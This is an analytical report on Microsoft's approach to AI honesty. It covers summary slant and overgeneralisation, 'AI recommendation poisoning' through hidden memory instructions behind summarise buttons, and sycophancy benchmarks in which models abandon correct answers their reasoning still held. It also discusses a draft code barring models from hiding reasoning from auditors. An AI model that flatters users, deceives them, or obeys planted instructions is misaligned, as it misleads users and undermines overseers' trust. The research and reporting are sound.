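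Summaries also often change the tone of their source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Phi-3-mini, one of Microsoft's small models, did worst, changing the tone of 34.5% of the reviews, compared with about 15% for the others.

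Most of the changes were only to or from neutral, and Phi-3-mini's most common change was to turn a positive review into a neutral summary. At most 4% of any model's summaries turned praise into criticism or vice versa. The classifier will also have made some mistakes.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examines interpretation rather than tone. In one of its examples, a human-written summary of a BBC article reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries can be compatible with the facts, but only the second offers an opinion about them.

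The researchers estimated how often 27 systems framed the story in 15,499 one-sentence summaries. Larger models such as GPT-4 often did so more than human writers, who framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Three language models did most of the labelling, and when they labelled a summary unframed, human experts disagreed about one time in six. Most of the systems are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that fluent, factually compatible summaries often include an interpretation.

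Slanted summaries affect readers' attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw none. Attitudes moved in the direction of the summary's slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The typical person who saw a favourable summary was therefore more favourable than roughly 60% of the people who saw none.

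Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries changed attitudes more at the top of the page, where search engines usually put them, than in the middle. The experimenters chose the slant, so the study doesn't measure how often real search summaries are slanted.

### Findings stated too broadly

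If an assistant turns "twelve of 40 patients improved" into "the drug improves symptoms", it drops the limits of the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models do this. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, including *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and looked for three changes:

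- A result about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

The newer models summarised 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of abstracts whose summary contained a general conclusion that the original did not.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
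|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

These figures understate how often models broaden conclusions, because 20 of the abstracts already had a general conclusion that could not be broadened. LLaMA broadened 71 of the other 80, or 89%.

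Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have led to more of them, much as people told not to think of something think of it more, but they didn't test this. They also suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers because human raters prefer them. Removing most of the randomness from a model's word choice cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

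The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the full articles as in expert-written summaries of the same articles. But those experts were writing for doctors, and a university press office might have done worse. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The study measured only departures from the source, so some of the broader claims may well have been true.

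In principle, a strict groundedness check should catch many of these changes. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The trial does not show whether this holds for people who were not in it, so a strict checker should flag the sentence. It should also flag any answer that drops a limit stated in the source, such as a dose, a period or a group of patients. If the paper itself makes the broad claim, even in a single careless sentence, the answer is grounded and should pass.

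Real detectors may not catch such changes, since the difference may be only a verb tense or a missing "in this trial". A checker that flagged every case would annoy most of its users. There appears to be no public test of Microsoft's service on this kind of error.

Using a general language model as the judge adds a further risk, because it may not flag a broad claim such as "the drug improves symptoms". *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions and generalisations higher than both experts and lay people did. ChatGPT-5 preferred broad wording for science reporting, which the human participants clearly disliked.

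### Slanted and planted sources

When a source is slanted, a more faithful answer can mislead more. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that made the treatment sound beneficial even though the main result was not statistically significant. Each abstract had a rewritten version without the favourable wording. In one pair, both versions had the same main result, but the original described the treatment as "as effective as" its comparator and the rewrite described it as "not more effective".

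The researchers asked 22 models to rate how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, cancer experts rated the treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the slanted version of an abstract. The gap was larger for every model. The models also wrote plain-language summaries that kept the slant. Three models that graded these summaries rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a slanted abstract. No patients read the summaries, so the effect on people is unknown.

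Some models could recognise the slant when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 97% of the abstracts correctly, although the average across models was only 67%. An assistant could therefore warn readers about a slanted abstract, but a groundedness check doesn't test for slant.

Companies have also started to influence which sources an assistant prefers, a practice Microsoft (2026) calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A website offers a button for summarising a page with the visitor's AI assistant, but the button also passes the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores that instruction in its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

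Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different instructions of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in fields including health, finance and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. The researchers counted attempts and note that success varied between assistants and over time. Their examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract with a supplier that an assistant was told to praise.

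A groundedness check is poorly suited to detecting a preference that a company has planted in an assistant. If the assistant recommends a supplier and accurately quotes the supplier's website, every claim has a source, even though the planted preference led the assistant to choose that source over its competitors. AI disclosure doesn't help either, since the user already knows that the advice comes from an AI system and may trust it more for that reason. Microsoft's statement that it takes no undisclosed commission for Copilot's recommendations could even make the advice seem more impartial than it is, because the statement is still true when the company that planted the preference paid Microsoft nothing.

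Microsoft has responded by filtering known attack patterns, separating users' instructions from outside content, and monitoring continuously. It says some previously reported behaviours no longer work. The separation may be hard to apply here because the hidden instruction arrives in the box where users type their own requests. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can view and delete what the assistant has stored about them, but they would need a reason to check.

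### The case for a narrower duty

Microsoft has a good reason to concentrate on fidelity, because people can measure it. Two people who compare "twelve patients improved" with the trial report will almost always agree that the report supports it, and developers can test software against their answers. Whether the sentence is a fair summary depends on who is reading. A patient choosing a treatment needs to know about the dropouts, while a researcher who only wants the number who improved may not.

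People disagree about what counts as balance on political subjects. To score answers for balance, someone at Microsoft would have to decide which arguments about abortion or taxation every answer must include, and many users would object whatever the company chose. Human writing isn't a neutral model to copy, since journalists often frame political stories. The broadcasters who graded Copilot's news answers also varied widely in how often they found important context missing. If a company promises only that answers will match their sources, outsiders can at least check whether they do.

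This argument is convincing against a single score for balance but much weaker against narrower tests. A test that swaps the gender in a care record requires agreement only that a man and a woman with the same needs should get the same description, not agreement about the ideal summary. Scope can also be measured. When an independent researcher repeated part of Peters and Chin-Yee's coding without knowing which texts came from models, agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

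In some fields, people also largely agree on what a summary shouldn't leave out. Few doctors would defend one that reported a drug's benefits but omitted that nearly a quarter of the patients stopped taking it because of side effects.

### What Microsoft checks besides fidelity

Microsoft does more in health than in any other area to go beyond matching answers to their sources. Its consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. According to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), Copilot gives prominence to health organisations in 50 countries. Microsoft's clinical team checks these organisations against the National Academy of Medicine's principles for credible sources. More than 230 doctors from over 24 countries also advise on Copilot Health, which combines this information with users' medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft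 has since opened a preview to American subscribers to its personal Microsoft 365 plans, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*.

Microsoft AI's *Health Check* states that Copilot's health answers draw on thousands of credible sources. The announcements don't list these sources or explain how Microsoft weighs them against each other. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described them as "ranked by credibility and popularity". Popularity is an odd criterion for medical information, because a widely read page can be wrong. The March 2026 launch announcement doesn't mention popularity, which leaves open whether Microsoft still uses it.

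Choosing sources this way improves on a groundedness check, which doesn't distinguish between a national health service and a supplement seller. It should keep out many bad pages, and it makes it harder for a company to get itself included through a hidden instruction. Copilot Health also keeps its conversations and data separate from the rest of Copilot. This might block a preference planted in the general assistant, although Microsoft presents the separation as a privacy measure.

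Choosing good sources can't do much about slant within them. Microsoft names *The Journal of the American Medical Association* among Copilot's sources, and medical journals publish slanted abstracts. An earlier study cited by Yun and colleagues found favourable spin in about 60% of a sample of abstracts whose main results were not significant. Choosing good sources also doesn't stop the assistant from leaving out side effects when it summarises those sources.

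Foundry's Response Completeness evaluator is the closest thing developers have to a check for omissions. It compares an answer with a reference answer that the developer supplies. In Microsoft's example, an assistant reports that a shareholder meeting discussed efficiency and financing. The reference answer is that the meeting discussed the chief executive's pay, so the assistant's answer scores 1 out of 5. If the minutes covered all three subjects, the same answer would be fully grounded in them.

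If the reference answer includes the nine dropouts, this evaluator should mark down "twelve patients improved". If the reference answer also leaves them out, the summary would get full marks. The method works only for questions that a team has prepared in advance, because new questions from users have no reference answer.

Foundry's Relevance evaluator needs no reference answer and is supposed to consider completeness, but it compares the answer only with the question, not the source. "Twelve patients improved" therefore looks complete if the question was "Did any patients improve?"

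In May 2026, Microsoft's list of built-in evaluators included nothing for balance, framing or overgeneralisation. One evaluator covered "biased" content, but it was meant for discrimination and hate. Another could help against some planted content by testing whether an assistant obeyed instructions hidden in retrieved documents. For applications that answer from documents, Microsoft recommended combining evaluators for retrieval, groundedness, relevance and content safety. It left out Response Completeness, which was still in preview. A team that followed this recommendation would have no test designed to find the missing dropouts.

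Customers can write their own evaluators, a feature also in preview. A hospital could have a judge model read the source and the summary and check whether a summary that mentions a benefit also mentions any serious harm the source reports. That would catch the invented trial without a general definition of balance. The hospital would still have to test the judge model against its own doctors' decisions, and to think of the check before a misleading summary reached a patient.

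## Sycophancy and emotional reliance

An assistant can also mislead people about their own plans and conduct just by approving of them. Suppose someone asks Copilot about a plan to open a café. The rent is £6,000 a month, and they expect 50 customers a day to spend £4 each. Copilot replies, "You've set out your rent and expected sales clearly, and a neighbourhood café is a lovely idea. Go for it!" But sales of £200 a day come to £6,000 in a 30-day month, which would cover the rent but leave nothing for coffee or staff.

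This reply would probably pass a groundedness check. The plan sets out the rent and the sales, "lovely" is an opinion, and "Go for it" is advice, so no source contradicts any of it. A very strict checker might flag the opinion as unsupported, but an assistant limited to what the plan says couldn't criticise the plan either. In an ordinary chat, there may be no source to check against. Disclosure doesn't help much, because the user correctly learns from the notice in the window that an AI wrote the reply but still comes away believing that the plan is sound.

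### Testing whether a model gives in

Many sycophancy tests start from a question with a right answer and measure how often the model abandons that answer when the user disagrees. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a confidently wrong user who made a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight, when the sensors detect metal. The tested model "collapsed" only if it stated the false belief as a general truth, so partial concessions did not count.

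| Share of conversations in which the model had collapsed | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, false facts | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, false facts | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotypes | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stereotypes | 9% | 21% |

The figures for false facts include the 2–3% of questions that each model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, but the rates after five turns are already high. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

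How often a model gives in also depends on the subject. In single-turn tests with questions about images, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports sycophancy rates above 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 60% for GPT-5.4-Mini on a set of medical images. On a set about social stereotypes, the rates were about 1% and 20%, respectively. A company that tested only for agreement with prejudice could therefore get a reassuring result and still have an assistant that agrees with a wrong reading of a scan.

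### Testing whether a model takes the user's side

Other tests deal with conduct, where the right answer is less clear. A benchmark called ELEPHANT uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It covers four behaviours:

- Validation: the model affirms the user's feelings or actions.
- Indirectness: it softens criticism or advice.
- Framing: it accepts the user's description of the situation without challenging it.
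- Moral sycophancy: it tells both sides of the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

In one pair of posts, a 15-year-old asks whether they were wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother then asks whether she was wrong to go out. A morally sycophantic model tells both that they did nothing wrong. These answers could be consistent if nobody was at fault, but that is unlikely in most quarrels.

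Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used these posts to compare the models' public websites with the direct connections, called APIs, that developers use. Across the four behaviours, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases on its website and 63.6% through the API. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 63.8% and 45.4%. DeepSeek, however, cleared both sides of a quarrel more often through the API (82.3% of cases) than on its website (43%).

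Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their public chatbots extra instructions to be warm and supportive, and that these instructions increase sycophancy, but their study could not establish the cause. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues looked mainly at overt praise and found almost no difference for GPT-5. ELEPHANT may count some ordinary kindness as sycophancy, since telling a jealous husband that his feelings are natural can be true and considerate.

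AI judges are better at scoring sycophancy overall than at telling its forms apart. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two judges' overall scores for the same 5,000 responses were closely correlated (0.95). But when sorting the responses into five classes, each judge was right only about 58% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A product team that relied on such a judge might learn that its assistant had become more sycophantic without learning what to fix.

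None of these tests covers Copilot or the MAI models that Microsoft trains itself, and published sycophancy tests of either are hard to find. Copilot uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results above are relevant, but the versions may differ and Microsoft adds its own instructions. If the same model can behave so differently on its maker's website and through the API, nobody can work out Copilot's sycophancy rate from tests of the underlying models.

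### Why users come back for more

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2026, examines how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the models came from Microsoft, according to the Associated Press (2026).

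The Decoder reported that people approved of a user's actions in 39% of cases and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so even the least sycophantic model approved in about 77% of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that AI affirms users "49% more" than people do, which fits these figures only if it means 49 percentage points.

The researchers also had people discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. The New York Times' *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) describes one man who had argued with his partner about whether he should have talked to his ex-girlfriend. He began by admitting that he might have played down his partner's feelings, but a few messages later he had decided that her anger was a red flag.

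Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a more critical one, possibly because it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. They also trusted it more, rated its answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, according to Fortune. These are stated intentions after a short experiment, so they don't prove that people become dependent over months. But they give companies a commercial reason not to reduce flattery, and because participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, user ratings are a poor way to detect it.

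The effect did not depend on age, personality or attitude to technology. "Everyone is susceptible," said Pranav Khadpe, a co-author who has since joined Microsoft.

### The Sensitive Interactions Policy

Microsoft's main rules on emotional reliance are in the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which it wrote as part of the re-engineered Standard. The policy covers open-ended conversations in which the system remembers the user and adapts to them across sessions. According to Microsoft, it requires techniques to prevent anthropomorphic behaviour, which makes the system seem human. It also sets boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement" and requires stronger safeguards for young people.

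In practice, teams use standing instructions to the model, software that detects harmful content, and prepared responses for users who mention suicide or self-harm. For young people, Microsoft adds age-based limits on access, parental controls and extra protections for adolescents. It has also added tests of AI companionship to its internal benchmarks and consulted teenagers from several regions. It is working with other organisations on shared tests for psychological and social risks, such as how a chatbot handles a crisis and whether it gives advice it isn't qualified to give.

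Microsoft's description of the policy does not mention sycophancy. The policy itself does not seem to be public, so it may contain rules on flattery that outsiders can't see. Judging by the description, though, the policy is about the relationship between user and system, and an assistant can flatter someone without any relationship. If the café owner asked one question in a work account, with memory off and no sign of emotion on either side, the conversation probably wouldn't trigger the policy.

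The policy may still reduce sycophancy indirectly. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If Microsoft's teams make Copilot less like an affectionate friend, it may also disagree with users more readily.

Microsoft's public design guidance tells designers not to suggest that an AI system has "emotions, consciousness, or social bonds". Yet in late 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot an animated character called Mico, which changed colour and expression to show support during conversations. In 2026 Microsoft announced that it was moving Mico from voice conversations to a feature called Learn Live. It said that Mico had helped it learn about "warmth, expressiveness, and how people want to talk with AI" and that it was using those lessons in Copilot, which suggests that it doesn't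 regard warmth mainly as a risk.

### Real Talk, a mode that could disagree

Microsoft launched Real Talk, a Copilot mode that was its most direct answer to sycophancy, alongside Mico. Briefly's *Microsoft's latest Copilot feature drop is here* said the mode was meant to make conversations less sycophantic and more challenging. Users could choose the depth and style of answers and view Copilot's reasoning. According to Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI*, Copilot might question a user's assumptions or offer a different point of view.

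By early March 2026 Microsoft had already closed the mode and archived users' conversations. "Real Talk was always an experiment," the company said in a statement quoted in Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026). Microsoft said it would build what it had learned into Copilot as a whole. If that works, it would be better than a separate mode, because the people who most need to hear a contrary view are probably the least likely to turn on a mode that offers one. But Microsoft doesn't appear to have published any measurement of whether Copilot disagrees with users more than it used to.

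Some users missed Copilot's Real Talk mode. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) wrote that the mode had pushed back, exposed flaws in arguments and admitted what it didn't know.

It is hard to tell from such accounts whether Real Talk was more honest or only blunter. The reviewer at Windows Latest liked that it criticised Microsoft when asked about AI in Windows, and thought this came from Copilot's memory of the reviewer's interest in trying out versions of Windows. If Copilot criticised Microsoft because the reviewer was likely to agree, that was also a kind of flattery. Microsoft had told the site that Real Talk was meant to make conversations more human-like and increase engagement. Making conversations more human-like is close to what the Sensitive Interactions Policy is supposed to prevent.

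### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to Microsoft and 12 other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group had 42 members, and the companies also included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The attorneys general described deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and sexual conversations with children, but did not link any of these cases to Copilot.

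They defined sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example through flattery, validating doubts or fuelling anger. They blamed it partly on training that rewards models for answers people like. They called an output "delusional" if it is false or likely to mislead the user, including when the system presents itself as human. This category is much broader than ungrounded content.

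The attorneys general argued that companies might be breaking state laws against defective products and against unfair or deceptive practices. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The companies were to:

- write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and train the people who rate models' answers to follow them
- test models for these outputs before release, publish the results, and recall products they could not fix
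- keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently on the screen where people type
- put named executives in charge, and keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue
- let outside auditors test systems and publish their findings without the company's approval
- tell users directly if they had been exposed to a potentially harmful output of this kind.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. It was already working with some of the same officials. In November, the North Carolina Department of Justice (2025) had announced a task force on AI safeguards, led by the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, with Microsoft and OpenAI as partners.

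Some of Microsoft's measures overlap with the demands. The Sensitive Interactions Policy covers systems that seem human, and Copilot Chat for organisations has a notice that Microsoft says is always visible. But the notice warns that content may be incorrect, which is unlikely to make the café owner suspect that Copilot praised the plan to please them. Microsoft has not published sycophancy results for Copilot. Telling individual users that a chatbot had flattered them would be new for any company.

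On 14 October 2026, eight states, five of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI in their own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this could reinforce dangerous beliefs. The states want penalties and changes to the product. No court has ruled on the allegations.

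Much of the alleged deception is in OpenAI's own statements. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. The states could win on that point without a court deciding that flattery is itself deceptive. Microsoft is not the target of these suits, but it sells products that use OpenAI's models, so a ruling on designing chatbots to be agreeable would matter to it too.

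### Poor quality or deception?

Microsoft's arrangements mostly treat emotional reliance as a wellbeing issue, and Real Talk treated agreeableness as a product quality issue. This has some merit. A lot of what researchers count as sycophancy involves tone, and someone who has just lost a job may need sympathy before criticism. Some undeserved praise also comes from poor judgement. If a model fails to detect the problems in the café's finances, its praise is a mistake, and the remedy is a more capable model.

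Tang and colleagues' results are difficult to explain by ignorance alone. The team examined the written reasoning of models that make it available, in cases where the models gave in to the user. In 50% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the conversation about traffic lights, the reasoning from DeepSeek's model described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches an answer, and these results don't cover models whose reasoning is hidden.

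Park and colleagues define deception without requiring intent, so their definition would cover sycophancy even if nobody could read a model's reasoning. That seems right for factual answers and for verdicts on plans or conduct, where the user wants the truth but the model says what will please them. The definition fits tone less well, and it doesn't cover emotional reliance, because a lonely person could come to depend on a chatbot that never told them anything false.

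If sycophancy is only a quality problem, a company standard can let each team choose an acceptable rate, as the 2022 text does for other errors. A team could accept a higher rate in a product for casual conversation than in one for business advice. It could also offer disagreement as an option, as Microsoft did with Real Talk.

If sycophancy is deception, the standard needs a rule that the assistant must not change its assessment of the facts to suit the person asking. The rule would have to apply to every product, including those with no memory or emotional content, and labeling an answer as AI-written would not satisfy it. Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct has provisions on flattery and dependence, but it doesn't cover the models from other companies that Copilot uses.

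Teams could test such a rule by asking about the same facts from different points of view. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a test from the Syco-Bench set that measures whether a model sides with the user over the user's friend. Similarly, a tester at Microsoft could submit the café plan to Copilot twice with the same figures, once as their own idea and once as a stranger's request for investment. If Copilot praised the first version but pointed out in the second that the sales would barely cover the rent, the second answer would show that Copilot could do the sum. The tester could then argue with the honest answer for five or ten turns to see whether Copilot stuck to it.

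## The draft Code of Conduct for Microsoft's own models

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's MAI models, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which sets out in about 15,000 words how those models should behave. The 2022 Standard, which gives instructions to staff, never uses the word "deceive". According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*, one of the draft's principles is that nobody should engineer the models to deceive users.

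Mynavi News' *「AIは人間ではなく道具」Microsoftが示したAI行動規範、Anthropicとの違いは* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI spent nearly half a year on the draft. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the draft's overriding objective is meaningful human control over AI. Several of its honesty provisions serve that objective, so they protect the people who supervise a model at least as strongly as the people who talk to it.

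The draft Code of Conduct for Microsoft's own models is easy to confuse with the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which Microsoft wrote for its customers. The customer code forbids a company from passing off a chatbot as a person, while the draft covers what the model should do if a company tries.

### Which rules a customer can change

The draft ranks its own rules first, followed by operators' policies and then users' wishes. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on MAI models. Operators and users can customise a model's behaviour, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes two groups of rules that neither can override. Absolute Constraints cover serious harms such as help with weapons, and Human Control Requirements keep models open to correction, interruption and shutdown.

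| Conduct | What the draft asks of MAI models | Can an operator change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding actions or information from human auditors | Never do it | No, it is a Human Control Requirement |
| Harmful manipulation at scale, malicious deepfakes | Never help with it | No, it is an Absolute Constraint |
| Deceiving an individual user | Not to be engineered for it | Unclear |
| Claiming feelings or consciousness | Don't do it | Unclear |
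| Encouraging dependence or emotional attachment | Discourage it | Unclear |

The uncertainty in the third row could affect whether a business can use a model to mislead its customers. Suppose a gym builds a membership assistant on an MAI model and instructs it to tell people they can cancel for free, when the contract has a £100 fee. The draft outranks the gym's policy, so it seems the model should refuse to say this. But operators can customise much of what a model does, and Help Net Security's summary doesn't list ordinary deception of a user in either of the two protected groups. If the ban on deception is only a default, the gym might be able to change it.

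Honesty's rank in the draft would also affect small falsehoods. Under the draft, models should weigh the likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility of any harm a request might cause. This is sensible for a question about household chemicals, but applied to honesty it would excuse a lot of flattery, since telling one person that a dull poem is moving does little harm and is easily put right. A firm rule against deceiving users would prevent models from weighing harm this way.

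As Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the order of authority governs only the model's behaviour and leaves law and contracts unchanged. The gym would therefore still be violating Microsoft's code for customers, which already bans using its AI services to deceive, and consumer law would probably apply too. Unlike those rules, the draft could lead the model to refuse to tell the lie.

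Hennis also points to a clause that gives outside material, such as web pages, files, the output of software tools and messages from other AI systems, no authority by default. A sentence hidden in a web page that tells the model to recommend a certain supplier should therefore have no effect. The clause helps less against "recommendation poisoning", because the hidden instruction then arrives as part of the user's own request, which does have authority.

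### Deception by design and by accident

Reports differ, perhaps importantly, on the rule about deceiving users. According to The Straits Times, models should not be "engineered" to deceive users. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) gives the rule as an instruction to the model, "Don't deceive users", and presents it as shared by Microsoft's draft and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January.

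A ban on engineering deception applies to the people who train the model, and they could obey it and still produce a deceptive model. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their makers' published rules, recounts OpenAI's explanation that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made the model more sycophantic. This happened even though OpenAI's own rulebook explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and nobody needs to have intended it. On the narrower reading of Microsoft's rule, the company could make the same mistake without breaking it, but on the broader reading the model's behaviour would be a breach whatever caused it.

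The broader reading of "Don't deceive users" is more useful, and it gives the draft a rule that the 2022 Standard lacks. The Standard's disclosure goal and a team's groundedness criterion don't cover an assistant that claims to have run a test it never ran, or that praises a business plan whose figures don't add up. The draft's rule covers both because it depends on what the user ends up believing, regardless of whether there was a source document or the window carried an AI notice.

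The rule's scope depends on what counts as deceiving. In ordinary use, deceiving includes misleading someone with true statements, so the drug-trial summary that omits the nine dropouts could be a breach. But the traditional definition requires intent, and a trainer or a court could argue that a language model has none. The draft would be much easier to apply if it adopted a definition that doesn't require intent, such as Park and colleagues'.

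The rule as reported also protects only users. If a landlord asks an MAI model to write a misleading letter to a tenant, the landlord is the user and is not deceived. The tenant has to rely on other rules, such as the customer code's ban on using the services to deceive.

Another clause gives the rule some force when models work as agents. An MAI model should fail at its task if succeeding would "meaningfully" violate the draft. For example, a manager might ask an agent for a report on twelve months of sales when the file for March is missing. If making up a plausible figure for March would count as deceiving the manager, the agent should report only the other eleven months. The manager may find this annoying, and Hennis sensibly advises companies to warn their service desks that a model that stops short may be working as designed. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument about rounding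 and small guesses, but inventing a whole month's sales should clearly count as a violation.

### Feelings, consciousness and flattery

The draft states that MAI models "are not conscious". According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, Microsoft should not build them to imitate consciousness, and they should not claim feelings, motivations or rights. This addresses a false belief that an AI label does not correct, since a user can know that a companion chatbot is software and still believe it when it writes that it missed them.

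Microsoft's main stated reason is that training models to imitate conscious states makes them harder to contain and align. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has also made an argument more closely related to honesty. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* explains his argument that trainers can get a model to talk about satisfaction or discomfort whether or not it experiences either, and that such talk can shape how people understand the system.

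The draft's certainty is harder to defend. It states flatly that Microsoft's models are not conscious, yet Microsoft acknowledged in announcing it that "the science of AI consciousness is far from settled". A model trained to repeat the draft's statement to users would sound more certain than Microsoft has reason to be. Anthropic's constitution calls the company "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, which seems more candid. Microsoft could keep its ban and avoid this problem by having a model decline to claim feelings, tell the user that Microsoft does not regard it as conscious, and add that researchers disagree.

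Under the draft, models should discourage patterns of interaction that lead to excessive reliance or emotional attachment. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) adds that this touches on flattery. It is unclear from this wording whether flattery has its own rule or is covered only by the rule on dependence. The difference matters if, for example, someone asks a single question about a plan to open a café and gets a flattering answer. One such answer creates no dependence, so a rule about dependence would not cover it, and the Sensitive Interactions Policy probably doesn't either. If flattery has no rule of its own, the ban on deceiving users would have to cover this case.

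Anthropic's constitution is more direct here. At a Harvard panel in September, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain read out a line from it: "Claude should avoid being sycophantic or trying to foster excessive engagement." This line names the behaviour itself, so it applies from the first conversation onward.

### What a model may not hide from its supervisors

The draft's clearest honesty rule forbids MAI models from disguising the traces of their actions or hiding information from the people who audit them. Operators can't switch this rule off. Digital Trends reports that it also forbids the models from hiding their reasoning from reviewers.

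According to InfoCom, Microsoft also commits not to allow communication that people can't readily understand, either in a model's step-by-step reasoning or between AI systems. The rule is meant to let researchers, or software acting for them, monitor how the models work. Without it, models can drift into abbreviations or codes that work for the task but that people can't understand.

Readable reasoning could also help with deception of users, since Tang and colleagues found that it may still contain the correct position when the reply gives in to a mistaken user. Someone who reads the reasoning can distinguish a model that lacked the correct answer from one that had it and withheld it, which is impossible from the reply alone. However, the rule entitles Microsoft's reviewers to see the reasoning, not the person asking about traffic lights or a café, so that person benefits only if a reviewer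 notices the problem and somebody fixes it.

The rule also covers only concealment, so a model that keeps a full, legible record for auditors would comply with it even if the model told a user something false.

### Turning fifteen behaviours into scores

Microsoft is developing a set of tests, called Humanist AI Evaluations, to go with the draft. The initial method identifies 15 foundational behaviours, including transparency and support for human autonomy. These are too broad to score, so Microsoft divides each one into traits, then diagnoses and marks answers trait by trait.

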